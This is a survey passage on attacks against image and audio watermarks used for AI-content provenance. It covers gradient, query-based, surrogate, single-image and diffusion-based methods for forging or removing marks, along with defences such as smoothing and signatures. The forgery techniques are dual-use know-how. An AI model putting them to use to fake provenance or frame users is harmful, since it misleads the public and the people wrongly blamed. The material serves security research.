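The thresholds Ko and Kim measured on real images were lower still. For another experiment in the same paper, they report a threshold of 58% matching bits for TrustMark, where unmarked images average about 48%. For InvisMark, the threshold is 49%, and unmarked images average 41%. Random bits would match about 50% of the InvisMark payload, so they would pass more often than not. The low average suggests that InvisMark's decoder returns similar bits for many unmarked images, and that these bits happen to disagree with the test payload. If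 Ko and Kim used the same thresholds for the white-box attack, some of the images they counted as InvisMark forgeries may have had more than half the payload wrong.

The second problem is that the changes are too small to store. They average 0.04 grey levels for TrustMark. If the original image had whole grey levels and no value moved by as much as half a level, saving the altered image would round every value back to the original. Ko and Kim describe no rounding step in the attack.

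The changes seem to have been spread over most of the values in each image. For all six watermarks in the table, dividing the change by the number of steps gives 0.017 to 0.024 grey levels per step, as one would expect if each step moved most values by the same tiny amount. Most of these images would then probably lose their forged mark when saving rounds the values. A few larger changes could survive rounding. For example, a shift of one full grey level in 0.17% of the values has the same PSNR as the average TrustMark forgery.

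This weakness comes from how Ko and Kim counted successes and doesn't make the decoders any safer. The average attack on TrustMark stopped with more than 147 of its 150 steps and about 98% of its budget unused. An attacker could use the rest to get more bits right and to make the changes large enough to survive rounding.

### Getting every bit right

If a payload is the number of a provenance record, the forger has to get all its bits right, or enough for error correction to recover the rest. Ko and Kim didn't test this. Jiang and colleagues were studying removal, but their search is in effect a test of writing a chosen payload, because it accepts a perturbation only if the decoded string matches a random target in at least 99% of its bits. That means all 30 bits for HiDDeN and at least 254 of 256 for UDH.

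They report how often the images evaded detection, not how often the search met this condition. But their predicted evasion rates assume that the search always met it, and the measured rates were close to the predictions. This is indirect evidence that the attack usually wrote the string. The images already carried a watermark, so the attack had to flip bits that the encoder had pushed away from the decision boundary. Writing the same strings into unmarked photographs should be no harder.

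Steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary-looking files, provides more direct evidence. In fixed neural network steganography, the sender carries out a targeted attack on an existing network, changing an image by gradient descent until the network outputs the message. The cooperating receiver runs the same network on the image to read the message.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, tested it on the decoder of SteganoGAN, an existing system for hiding messages. The messages had one bit per pixel of a 256×256 image, or 65,536 bits. The loss combined cross-entropy on the message bits with a penalty on visible changes, especially in smooth areas. Further terms made the message hard to read without a secret key.

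On 100 everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection, 0.0002% of the bits were wrong, at a PSNR of 40 dB. This is an average of 0.13 wrong bits per image, so at least about 85% of the images must have carried the whole message without error. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible messages, far too many to search through.

On photographs of faces, the attack even outperformed SteganoGAN's own encoder, which was trained together with the decoder. The attack's gradient search left 0.0003% of the bits wrong at 39 dB, compared with 3.9% at 26 dB for the encoder. The search can keep correcting errors in each image, whereas the encoder has to write its message in one pass.

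Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of rounding. Their method rounds the image to whole grey levels in every iteration, so the search can repair any bits that rounding flips. When they rounded only at the end, the error rate on faces rose from 0.0003% to 0.65%, or from about 0.2 wrong bits per image to more than 400. An attacker can therefore handle rounding only by including it in the search, much as expectation over transformation includes rotation. Ko and Kim's method would also need to include rounding when it creates forgeries.

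Longer messages distort the image more. On faces, doubling the message to two bits per pixel lowered the PSNR by 3.05 dB, almost exactly what the linear calculation predicts. The drop was 3.8 dB on MS-COCO and 6.3 dB on DIV2K, a set of high-quality photographs, so the square-root rule can underestimate the distortion. Message length is also limited. At four bits per pixel, the message has 262,144 bits, more than the image has colour values, and 14% of the bits were wrong on MS-COCO. *Cover-separable Fixed Neural Network Steganography via Deep Generative Models* (2024) notes that earlier methods of this kind leave clearly visible noise above that length. Watermark payloads are far shorter, at 30 to 256 bits.

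The decoder can be a network that wasn't built for messages. Luo and colleagues hid 65,536 bits using DnCNN, a network trained to remove noise from photographs, and read back 97% of them correctly at 32 dB. A 3% error rate would be too high for most record numbers without strong error correction, but the result shows how much control a small perturbation can give over a network's output.

Steganography is still an easier case than watermarking in one respect. SteganoGAN's decoder returns its bits pixel by pixel, so bits in different parts of the picture depend mostly on different values. HiDDeN's decoder averages over the whole picture, so every bit depends on the same pixels and correcting one bit can disturb the others more. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this interference doesn't prevent an attack at 30 or 256 bits. Someone forging a provenance record would face an unmarked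 photograph, a recent robust decoder and a file saved in whole grey levels, and neither experiment combined all three.

### Audio watermarks

The same attacks work on recordings, where the perturbation changes sound samples instead of pixels. Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *Yours or Mine?*, credit the developers of AudioSeal, a neural audio watermark, with first showing in 2024 that an attacker with access to the detector could both remove and forge marks. Another group then tested a wider range of audio watermarks against both attacks.

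Yao and colleagues studied replacement, which they call overwriting. They imagine a dispute in which an owner reveals the secret message hidden in a recording, and an arbiter checks whether the detector reads the same message. The attacker tries to make the detector read the attacker's message instead. Yao and colleagues tested AudioSeal and two other systems, Timbre and WavMark, on two large collections of speech.

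Their white-box attacker has the encoder instead of the decoder and doesn't compute any gradients. The attacker passes the marked recording through the encoder again with a new message, which succeeded in nearly 100% of cases. The encoder is built to write payloads, so someone who has it doesn't need an adversarial attack to write one.

The success rate doesn't measure everything the attack is said to achieve. It counts an attack as successful whenever the detector no longer reads the original message exactly, so a single wrong bit is enough. This criterion suits an arbiter who requires an exact match, but a detector with a threshold would ignore one wrong bit. The rate also doesn't show how often the detector read the attacker's own message correctly, so it is stronger evidence of removal than of replacement.

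### Neural decoders and an older scheme

These attacks may be easy because watermarks in general are vulnerable, or because neural networks now decode them. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) tests this for removal by comparing two neural watermarks, TrustMark and the 256-bit Videoseal, with Broken Arrows, a hand-designed scheme from 2008.

Broken Arrows carries no payload. A secret key defines a set of directions in the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at different scales. The detector projects the image onto these directions and measures the angle between the result and the nearest of several secret vectors. If the angle is small enough, it reports a watermark. The marked images therefore lie inside cones around the secret vectors, and the encoder pushes each image as far inside one of these cones as its distortion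 limit allows.

To make the comparison fair, Gesny and Giboulot turned the two neural decoders into similar detectors by treating the logits as a vector and measuring its angle to the vector of the correct payload. All three detectors had a false-positive rate of one in a million, and all three watermarks changed the image by the same amount, a PSNR of 42 dB. The test used 200 photographs at 1024×1024.

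Against the neural detectors, the white-box attack searched for the smallest change that removed the mark, using at most 250 steps. It succeeded with changes near 60 dB, close to the smallest that whole grey levels can represent. For Broken Arrows, Gesny and Giboulot gave the attacker the secret key and calculated the best possible attack directly. Removing every mark still required a change of about 40 dB, ten times as strong as the changes that worked against the neural detectors.

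At 42 dB, a mark changes the image by about 2 grey levels on average. Removing it from the neural systems required a change with about an eighth of that amplitude, while removing it from Broken Arrows required about 1.3 times that amplitude. In the linear illustration, flipping just enough bits to fall below the one-in-a-million threshold takes 46% of the mark's amplitude. Removing a mark is therefore considerably easier with the neural decoders than with a simple linear one. Gesny and Giboulot attribute this to blind spots in a network's detection region, which result from limited training data and are easy to find using the gradients.

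The gap probably applies only in part to forgery. An attacker with the Broken Arrows key can forge a mark by running the encoder, at the same 42 dB as its owner, so the difficulty of removing a mark doesn't protect against a forger who has the key. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep a small secret like this key. The neural decoders have no such key, so publishing a decoder gives an attacker everything needed to erase a mark or copy it to another image. But the Broken Arrows detector needs its key to run, so its owner can't let the public check images independently without also letting them forge marks.

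## Forging a payload without access to the decoder

A provider that keeps its decoder private denies forgers the gradients they need for a white-box attack. A forger may still be able to run the encoder, query a detector, train their own decoders, or collect watermarked images the provider has released. The type of access determines whether the forger can choose the payload or only copy one from an existing image.

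### With the encoder

Anyone with the encoder can write any payload. For example, *WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stability AI's watermark for Stable Diffusion carries the text "StableDiffusionV1" as a bit string. The encoder is public, so finding that string in an image is weak evidence of where the image came from.

If each user has a secret payload, the forger must also learn the victim's. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study a service that embeds any string a customer submits and later confirms whether an image carries it. They report an attack that starts from one image the victim has published and uses the embedding service to recover the victim's string bit by bit. The forger can then use the service's own encoder to embed the stolen string in any image.

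Some services assign the payload themselves, so customers can only get marks with the payload they were issued. Souček and colleagues tested a simple way to copy such a mark. They watermarked a plain grey image, extracted the mark and added it to other images. The decoders read 100% of the payload bits correctly for the CIN watermark, 83% for Video Seal, 80% for MBRS and 54% for TrustMark. Guessing would give 50%. The change to the images was tiny, at about 0.6 grey levels (a PSNR of 52.9 dB).

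This method copies whatever payload the service wrote. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, object to a similar attack because every forged image can be traced to the forger if payloads identify users. The forger can't frame anyone else this way, but can still make a genuine photograph look AI-made.

### With a detector that answers yes or no

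A forger who can only check whether an image is detected as watermarked can adapt the label-only attacks on classifiers, with "watermarked" as the target label. As in the Boundary Attack, the forger starts from an image that already has the target label, in this case a genuinely watermarked image, and changes it in small steps towards the photograph they want to forge the watermark on. They keep a step only if the detector still reports a watermark.

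*A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse procedure, watermark removal. The attacker distorts the marked image until the detector no longer finds the watermark, then gradually reduces the distortion. Removal has an easier starting point than forgery because the distorted image already resembles the one the attacker wants, whereas a forger usually starts from a picture of something else. The paper gives no query counts for forgery. The nearest comparison is a targeted label-only attack on an image classifier, which still changed ImageNet pictures by about seven grey levels after 20,000 queries. A detector's boundary may be easier or harder to follow than a classifier's.

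The payload in the forged image is a copy, most likely of the one in the starting image. If the detector accepts the payloads of many users, the forger can't tell from a "yes" which payload matched. The search also ends close to the detection threshold, so the forged image may have several wrong bits. That is accurate enough for a label but not for looking up a provenance record. To write a payload of their choice, the forger would need information about individual bits, for example from a detector that returns the decoded string.

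Some detectors return a confidence level as well as a yes or no, as Amazon's public detector for its Titan image generator did when Dong and colleagues tested it. Even a coarse score like this can help an attacker's search.

### With decoders trained at home

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who has neither the decoder nor any way to query it. The attacker trains up to 100 watermarking systems as surrogates, each on a different random sample of images, then looks for one perturbation that works on all their decoders. For K surrogate decoders S₁ to S_K, with target strings t₁ to t_K, the attacker has to

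minimise (1/K) · Σᵢ d(Sᵢ(x_w + δ), tᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

where x_w is the watermarked image, d is the mean squared difference between the decoder's output and its target, and r is the perturbation budget. The attack runs PGD and stops once the decoded strings match their targets closely enough. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of setting the targets: a different random string for each surrogate, the same random string for all of them, and the reverse of the string each surrogate already reads from the image. Reversed strings worked best, probably because the search can flip the least stable bits first. Computing a perturbation for each surrogate separately and then averaging them failed.

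The attack was built to remove watermarks, and it does so well. Against a 30-bit HiDDeN decoder with the same architecture as the surrogates, 40 surrogates were enough for every image to evade detection, with a largest pixel change of 0.09 of the full range, or about 23 grey levels. A ResNet-based decoder took 60 surrogates and a largest change of 36 grey levels. With 100 surrogates, the evasion rate was above 85% for every architecture and payload length in the main experiment. It was above 77% for five watermarking methods when half the surrogates were HiDDeN models and the other half modeled StegaStamp, another neural watermark. Earlier transfer attacks mostly had evasion rates of 0%.

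These maximum changes are more than ten times the white-box budget of 2/255, though they overstate how much the images changed overall. When the largest value exceeds the budget, the method scales down the whole perturbation instead of clipping that value, so most values can change far less than the maximum. The altered images had an average structural similarity above 0.92, where 1 means identical.

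A forger needs the private decoder to output the chosen string. Hu and colleagues expected that if many surrogates output the same random string, the private decoder probably would too, but they don't report how often it did. High evasion rates can't confirm their expectation, because any string that matches about half the true payload also evades detection.

There is good reason to doubt that the string transfers, because decoders do not share a meaning for bit 7 the way classifiers trained on labelled photographs share a meaning for "cat". Training uses random strings, so a system with two bits swapped, or one bit reversed, would work just as well. Hu and colleagues also found that, in the altered images, bits with the same number were roughly independent across pairs of surrogates. A perturbation can damage features that many decoders share without making a decoder it was never tested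 on output a particular string. Hu and colleagues' experiments are therefore strong evidence that surrogates help to remove a mark, but not that surrogates let a forger choose or copy a payload.

### With one watermarked image

A published image contains the provider's mark, but mixed with the picture. Souček and colleagues try to separate the two with a network R that scores how clean an image looks. They train it on pairs consisting of an ordinary photograph x⁺ and a copy x⁻ spoiled with artificial waves, lines or noise. The loss is

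−log σ(R(x⁺) − R(x⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Training rewards the network for preferring the clean version. It uses no real watermarks.

The forger then runs gradient ascent on R to find the change δ that makes x_w − δ look cleanest. This δ is the estimated mark, which the forger adds to another image to make the forgery. An early version of R could be fooled, as neural networks usually can, and the ascent raised the score by adding checkerboard patterns instead of cleaning the image. Souček and colleagues fixed this by also training R on adversarially altered images, which raised the bitwise accuracy of forgeries on Video Seal from 49% to 83%.

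The table compares the result with other ways to forge a mark from samples. Averaging, introduced by Yang and colleagues, subtracts the average of many clean images from the average of many watermarked ones. Warfare trains a network to add the mark. The regeneration method adds noise to the watermarked image, cleans it with a diffusion model and treats the difference as the mark. Souček and colleagues tested each method on 100 images. The last column gives the average PSNR as a root-mean-square change.

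| Method | Watermarked images used | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-image estimate | 1 | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 6.9 |
| Regeneration | 1 | 100% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 11.9 |
| Averaging | 100 | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 12.5 |
| Warfare | 1,000 | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% | 2.7 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Warfare, which changed the images much less than the other methods. The grey-image method changed them less than any method in the table, and it matched the one-image estimate on CIN and Video Seal with about a twelfth of the change. Most of the estimated mark is probably leftover picture content that the decoder ignores.

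Averaging works on CIN and MBRS because their encoders add nearly the same pattern to every image. Video Seal's encoder adapts the pattern to each image, so averaging destroys it. However, a pattern taken from one image still works on another because the decoder depends little on the image. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both seem to depend on the image, which may explain why no method got above 61%. An encoder that adapts to each image therefore gives little protection if the decoder can read the same pattern on any image.

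All these methods only copy a payload, and often inaccurately. MBRS carries 256 bits, so a forgery with 83% bit accuracy gets about 44 wrong. That accuracy is well above the 61% needed to keep accidental matches below one in 10,000, but 44 errors is more than twice the 18 that the BCH code described earlier could correct. A detector would therefore count the forged image as watermarked, but the payload would not lead to the right provenance record. For TrustMark, the forgeries' 61% bit accuracy is only just above the 58% threshold that Ko and Kim measured at a 1% false-positive rate, and a stricter detector would reject the typical forgery.

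In *Robust Watermarks Leak*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extract the watermark from a single image with an ordinary pretrained image network. They group the network's internal features, assume that the two smallest groups respond to the watermark, and search for the change to the image that disturbs those features most. They then reverse this change and add it to a clean image, adjusting it further if the watermark depends on the picture. Detectors accepted all the forgeries for CIN, StegaStamp and PIMoG, 91% for HiDDeN, and 18% for RivaGAN. These figures average 82%, slightly below the 85% stated in the paper's conclusion. The detection thresholds were lenient, requiring only 57% to 62.5% of bits to match.

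### With thousands of watermarked images

Dong and colleagues' attack, WMCopier, collects 5,000 images with the same payload and trains a diffusion model on them. All these images carry the mark, so the model learns to reproduce it along with everything else. The forger then applies the model to an unmarked image in three steps:

1. Run the diffusion process backwards for 40 of its 100 steps, which turns the image into a partly noisy version of itself.
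2. Remove the noise with the trained model, which restores the picture and adds the mark. Starting from pure noise would distort the picture too much.
3. Adjust the result 100 times by gradient ascent on log p(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖₂², where p(x′) is the probability of x′ among watermarked images, estimated with the diffusion model, and λ sets the penalty for changing the original x.

On four open watermarks, the decoders read an average of 95% of the payload correctly from WMCopier's forgeries, and detectors with a 5% false-positive rate accepted 97% of them. Averaging achieved 55% and 11%. An older attack, which learns from pairs of images with and without the mark, achieved 84% and 94%, so WMCopier did better with less information. Its forgeries had an average PSNR of 32.9 dB, which is a change of almost six grey levels.

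Dong and colleagues also tested a commercial system, Amazon's Titan. They generated 5,000 images with it and forged its watermark on 400 other images, and Amazon's detector accepted 399 of them. They reported the problem to Amazon, which released an update on 28 March 2025 that it said made detection more robust. Amazon's statement doesn't give a forgery rate after the update, so the result is evidence only about the earlier system.

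To copy a payload, WMCopier relies on thousands of images that carry it. When the provider chose one of ten payloads at random for each image, the bitwise accuracy of forgeries fell to between 76% and 84%. With 100 payloads, it was about 70%. Dong and colleagues argue that more data overcomes this, because with 50,000 images the detector accepted about 94% of forgeries at a bitwise accuracy of 72%.

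Those last figures may be due to chance. A detector with 100 valid payloads compares each image with all of them. If the payloads have 32 bits, as in two of the four open watermarks, the best of 100 random matches will agree on 72% of the bits on average. A threshold of 22 matching bits would keep false positives below 5% for a single payload, but 92% of unmarked images would match at least one of the 100. Allowing for all 100 would raise the threshold to 26 bits, or 81%, and forgeries averaging 72% could hardly pass it that often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that extra data defeats a large set of payloads.

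WMCopier also failed on Tree-Ring, which embeds a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise. Detectors with a 5% false-positive rate accepted only 3% to 6% of the forgeries, about the same share as they would accept of unwatermarked images.

### Matching the starting noise

Tree-Ring puts a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise and carries no payload. Gaussian Shading encrypts a bit string and uses the result to set the signs of the noise values. Providers have assumed that forgers would need the provider's diffusion model to recover this noise.

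Müller and colleagues showed that another model is often good enough. Diffusion models usually work on a compressed version of the image, called its latent. Let v be the latent of the photograph the forger wants to mark, v_w the latent of a watermarked image, and N the process that runs the forger's model backwards from a latent to the starting noise. The forger has to

minimise ‖N(v + δ) − N(v_w)‖₂

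and then turn v + δ back into an image. If the provider's model leads to similar noise, its decoder finds the copied mark. In a second attack, the forger estimates the starting noise of the watermarked image and generates a completely new picture from it with a different prompt.

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the forger's model and four other models as the provider's. For Gaussian Shading, they set a false-positive rate of one in a million and counted a forgery as a success only if the system attributed it to the right user among 100,000. For Tree-Ring, they set a false-positive rate of 1%.

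| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, altered photograph | Gaussian Shading, new picture | Tree-Ring, altered photograph | Tree-Ring, new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 66% | 23% | 13% |

PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 use a different architecture from the forger's model, so these results can't come from copying the provider's network. Forgeries succeeded more often when the forger's and provider's models compressed images in similar ways. Trying several prompts and noise samples raised the success rate for new pictures on FLUX.1 to 88% for Gaussian Shading and 35% for Tree-Ring. But Müller and colleagues counted a success if any attempt passed, and a forger who can't query the detector wouldn't know which attempt that was.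 Ko and Kim later measured acceptance rates of 92% to 97% for forged Tree-Ring marks and 100% for forged Gaussian Shading marks.

The forger copies the encrypted pattern from a user's picture without decrypting it, which is enough to blame another image on that user. Writing a different payload would require the encryption key.

Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, simplify the attack by leaving out the diffusion process. Many different latents lead back to nearly the same starting noise, so each mark has a whole region of latents that decode to it. Jain and colleagues move the photograph towards this region by minimising

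‖E(x + δ) − E(x_w)‖₂ + λ‖δ‖₂

where E is the part of a diffusion system that compresses images. The attack succeeded on 79% to 94% of images for Tree-Ring and at least 97% for Gaussian Shading, RingID and WIND. The forger's compression network came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, though, and the provider used either the same version or version 2.0, so the experiment says little about unrelated models.

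According to *SemBind* (2026), this shortcut saves computation but reduces image quality and success compared with Müller and colleagues' attack. The difference in quality depends on the measure. For Gaussian Shading, Jain and colleagues' images had a PSNR of 28 to 34 dB, against 20 to 24 dB for Müller and colleagues' altered photographs. Their LPIPS scores were 0.19 to 0.37, against 0.12 to 0.25. LPIPS compares images using a neural network's features, and lower scores mean closer matches. Müller and colleagues attribute their low PSNR to slightly shifted edges, which change pixel values a lot but don't look very wrong.

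All these changes are far larger than those in white-box forgery, where the PSNR was 56 to 76 dB. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that the difference is partly unavoidable, because a forger without the provider's model can't reduce the distortion below a certain floor. This floor limits the quality of forgeries but doesn't prevent them, and neither does a stricter detection threshold. Müller and colleagues found that forged marks scored as high as genuine ones after ordinary noise, so a threshold that rejected the forgeries would also reject many real watermarks.

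### Whether robust marks are easier to copy

Several of these researchers argue that training a watermark to survive distortion makes it easier to copy. A decoder trained to recognise the mark despite noise can also recognise it despite the errors in a forger's copy.

The linear decoder from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose the encoder moves each bit's response up or down by 100, the image contributes a random response with a standard deviation of 50, and errors in the copied mark add independent noise with the same standard deviation. A copied bit is then correct with probability 92%. Halving the mark's strength lowers this to 76%. The same figures apply to a genuine mark in an image with that much added noise, so making this decoder more robust also makes it easier to fool with a copy.

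Ba and colleagues make a more general argument from information theory. To carry a given amount of information through stronger noise, a mark must itself be stronger, which eventually makes it visible. (Their printed inequality reverses the argument by giving the required strength as a maximum instead of a minimum.) Even when corrected, the argument shows only that robust marks must be strong, not that an outsider can separate the mark from the picture or that the decoder will accept it in another picture.

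Their experiments support the idea for some watermarks but not others. JPEG compression removed StegaStamp, PIMoG and CIN from at most 2% of test images, and the forgery attack succeeded on all three every time. Of the other two watermarks, RivaGAN survived compression better than HiDDeN but was much harder to forge. Compression removed RivaGAN's mark from 15% of images and HiDDeN's from 57%, while the attack forged 18% of RivaGAN marks and 91% of HiDDeN marks. Ba and colleagues suggest that these two marks depend more on the picture than the other three do.

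Zhang and colleagues compared robust and ordinary training more directly. They subtracted an estimate of the original picture from each watermarked image and found that the remainder contained more of the payload when the model had been trained for robustness. They also proposed a training method that reduces the payload information in this remainder, and reported that it greatly weakens the attacks without a loss of robustness. If so, the trade-off is avoidable and comes from how developers currently train watermarks.

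Jain and colleagues offer a related explanation for watermarks in the starting noise. They argue that Gaussian Shading, RingID and WIND should be easier to forge and harder to remove than Tree-Ring because they put more information into the noise. The forgery results fit this explanation. Müller and colleagues, for example, forged Gaussian Shading at least as often as Tree-Ring, despite a much stricter threshold for it. The removal results conflict, because Jain and colleagues found Gaussian Shading harder to remove, while Müller and colleagues erased it completely but left some Tree-Ring marks detectable.

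Robustness seems to make a mark easier to copy when the decoder ignores the picture. A decoder that checks whether the mark belongs to its picture could in principle be robust and still reject copies.

### How realistic each kind of access is

Watermarked images are the easiest resource for an attacker to get because providers release them to customers, who post them online. An attack that needs only one image is therefore realistic against almost any provider. Collecting 5,000 images with the same payload is realistic if the payload identifies the company or model, but much harder if it identifies a user. Dong and colleagues estimate that 20,000 images cost about $800, so 5,000 would cost around $200. Training surrogates requires nothing from the provider, but nobody in these studies used them to forge a payload.

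An attacker's access to an encoder depends on how the watermark is used. Dong and colleagues consider access unrealistic for AI image services, which add the mark during generation and don't let customers submit their own pictures for marking. Zhang and colleagues consider it normal for services that protect customers' own pictures, because customers pay these services to mark the images they submit. Anyone can use an open-source encoder.

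Researchers also disagree about whether detectors will stay secret. Hu and colleagues describe a provider that gives only trusted customers access to its detector. They also suggest keeping new watermarking methods confidential, because surrogates may not work against an unfamiliar design. According to Dong and colleagues' 2025 survey, Google's detector was not public, but Amazon's was.

One argument against keeping a decoder secret is that a watermark meant to inform the public needs a detector the public can use. The March 2026 draft of the European Code called for such a public mark. Private decoders can also leak. A provider can offer public checks while keeping the parameters private and limiting queries, which prevents white-box attacks and makes long searches harder. Secrecy is therefore still useful, but it can't stop a forger from copying a mark out of a published image.

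## Defences against a forced payload

A provider can harden its decoder with adversarial training or randomised smoothing, so that a small perturbation no longer changes enough bits to force a payload. It can also use signatures, proofs or secret keys. These leave the decoder as easy to manipulate as before, but the resulting bits don't count as evidence without a secret that the forger lacks.

### Training on distorted images

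Adversarial training held up comparatively well for classifiers, and developers can train watermark decoders on attacked images in the same way. Watermarking researchers often use "adversarial training" to mean milder methods, such as HiDDeN's training with simulated distortions. Jiang and colleagues use random Gaussian noise as the distortion in their 2024 work on certified watermarks.

This training helps against removal more than against forgery, because every distorted image used in it carries a watermark. The decoder learns to keep reading a payload despite distortion, but not how to treat an unmarked image that someone has altered to make it decode to a payload. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, noise training greatly reduced the share of watermarked images for which they couldn't rule out removal, but only slightly reduced the share of unmarked images for which they couldn't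 rule out forgery.

A developer could add attacked, unwatermarked images to the decoder's training data, but would have to decide what the decoder should return for them, since none of its possible bit strings means "no watermark". A separate detection logit, like the one in SynthID-Image, would at least provide a correct training target for these images.

Even with adversarial training, a decoder would mainly resist attacks similar to those it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, in which a strong attack removed the watermark from an adversarially trained decoder's images without visibly damaging them. That study concerns removal, but a forger who has the decoder's parameters can adapt to the training in the same way.

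### A median over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every perturbation up to a stated size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Jiang and colleagues adapted it from classifiers to watermark decoders. Their detector works in three steps:

1. Make N copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy.
2. Run the ordinary decoder on every copy and compute the bitwise accuracy for the issued payload w.
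3. Take the median of the N accuracies and report a watermark if it is at least τ.

Now suppose a forger adds a perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm below R to an unmarked image x. The median for the altered image can't exceed

the smallest y for which Pr(BA(D(x + η), w) ≤ y) ≥ Φ(R/σ)

where η is the random noise and Φ(a) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a standard deviations above its mean. The bound depends only on the original image. If R equals σ, Φ(1) is 84%, so the altered image's median can't exceed the 84th percentile of the accuracies for the original's noisy copies.

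The bound holds because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap. Moving an image by a distance R shifts the centre of its noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. If the shift is one standard deviation and at most 16% of the original's copies score above y, then at most half of the altered image's copies do, so their median score is no higher than y.

Jiang and colleagues smoothed a 30-bit HiDDeN decoder for 128×128 images, with σ at 0.1, τ at 0.83 and 10,000 copies per image. They assume the attacker knows the payload, the network's parameters and the smoothing procedure. The certified false-positive rate is the share of unmarked images whose bound reaches τ, so the guarantee can't rule out a forgery for those images. They publish these rates only as curves, without numbers for particular radii.

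The next table shows the size of change that each of three radii covers. The last column gives the bound, ignoring sampling error, for a hypothetical decoder whose bits become independent coin flips under noise. The detector requires 25 matching bits.

| ℓ2 radius R | Percentile that sets the bound | Root-mean-square change in grey levels | PSNR | Most bits a forger could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
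| 0.1 | 84.1 | 0.12 | 67 dB | 18 of 30 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 0.23 | 61 dB | 20 of 30 |
| 0.3 | 99.87 | 0.35 | 57 dB | 23 of 30 |

A real decoder tends to return similar bits for noisy copies of the same image, so the true bound is lower for some unmarked images and higher for others. An image that matches 24 bits by chance before the attack would be hard to certify at any useful radius.

### The reach and cost of the guarantee

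The guarantee can't extend much past the last row of the table. Jiang and colleagues require 99.9% confidence, and 10,000 copies can't establish any percentile above about 99.93 with that confidence. This limits R to about 0.32, or 0.37 grey levels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 can move the image by up to 1.74, more than five times as far, while keeping the change nearly invisible.

Doubling the radius to 0.64 with the same noise would take about 90 billion copies. Doubling the noise would also double the radius, but a σ of 0.1 is already 25 grey levels, and the decoder still has to read genuine marks in images with that much noise. Jiang and colleagues found that both too much and too little noise weaken the guarantee.

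Ko and Kim timed HiDDeN's decoder at about a millisecond per image, so decoding 10,000 copies takes about 10 seconds one at a time and less in batches. Detection without a certificate needs only a decent estimate of the median. Jiang and colleagues used 100 copies in their attack experiments because of limited computing power. With the same confidence requirement, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.15.

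The strongest attack tested on the smoothed decoder adapts to the smoothing. At each step, it decodes 100 noisy copies, picks the one with the median accuracy and follows its gradient. For small perturbations, false-positive rates were close to zero with or without smoothing. For larger ones, smoothing lowered the rates but didn't eliminate forgeries. A forger could probably do better by averaging the gradients over many noisy copies, as expectation over transformation does, so these rates may understate the danger.

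Smoothing also helped against an attacker who could only learn whether the detector reported a watermark. At a detection threshold of 0.83, this attack forged the watermark against the ordinary decoder but failed against the smoothed decoder. To compare the two, Jiang and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.63, or 19 of 30 matching bits, a level that one unmarked image in ten would reach by chance.

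The median measures how well an image matches a known payload but doesn't produce a payload, so it isn't enough for a system that needs the bits themselves to look up record numbers. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that takes a majority vote on each bit, which gave weaker certificates because it ignores correlations between the bits. Still, a forger who needs an exact string fails if even one wrong bit is certain to stay wrong. If the system uses the BCH code described earlier, which corrects 18 errors, 19 bits must be certain to stay wrong to guarantee that the forgery fails.

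### Signing a description of the picture

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, hide such a signature in the image:

1. A captioning network describes the picture in words.
2. The provider signs the description with its private key, which gives a 512-bit signature.
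3. The description and the signature go into a QR code of 53×53 squares, which has its own error correction.
4. An invertible neural network hides the QR code in the image.
5. To verify the image, someone runs the same network backwards, reads the code and checks the signature.

An ordinary encoder and decoder couldn't carry the signature. When Zhou and colleagues trained HiDDeN with 512-bit messages, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Their invertible network recovered the whole QR code from every unedited test image, but it changed 512×512 images by almost five grey levels (a PSNR of 34 to 35 dB). Verification takes about a hundredth of a second per 512×512 image in batches of 16.

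The signature blocks a new payload even if the forger controls every bit that the decoder reads. A white-box attack could make the network output any QR code, but the forger can't compute a valid signature for a description that the provider never signed. The network's gradients don't help with this, because the signature's security doesn't depend on the network.

A forger can, however, reuse an old payload by reading the description and signature from one genuine image and writing both into another. The signature still matches the description, so the basic check accepts the payload. Only comparing the description with the new picture would reveal the fraud, and Zhou and colleagues treat that comparison as supplementary. They overlook this case when they argue that gradient attacks fail because the attacker lacks the private key.

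The comparison has weaknesses. A vague description such as "a man standing in front of a building" fits many pictures, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in more general terms. A more detailed description needs a denser QR code, which survives editing less well. The captioning network is also open to targeted attacks, so a forger might perturb the new picture until the network gives it the old description.

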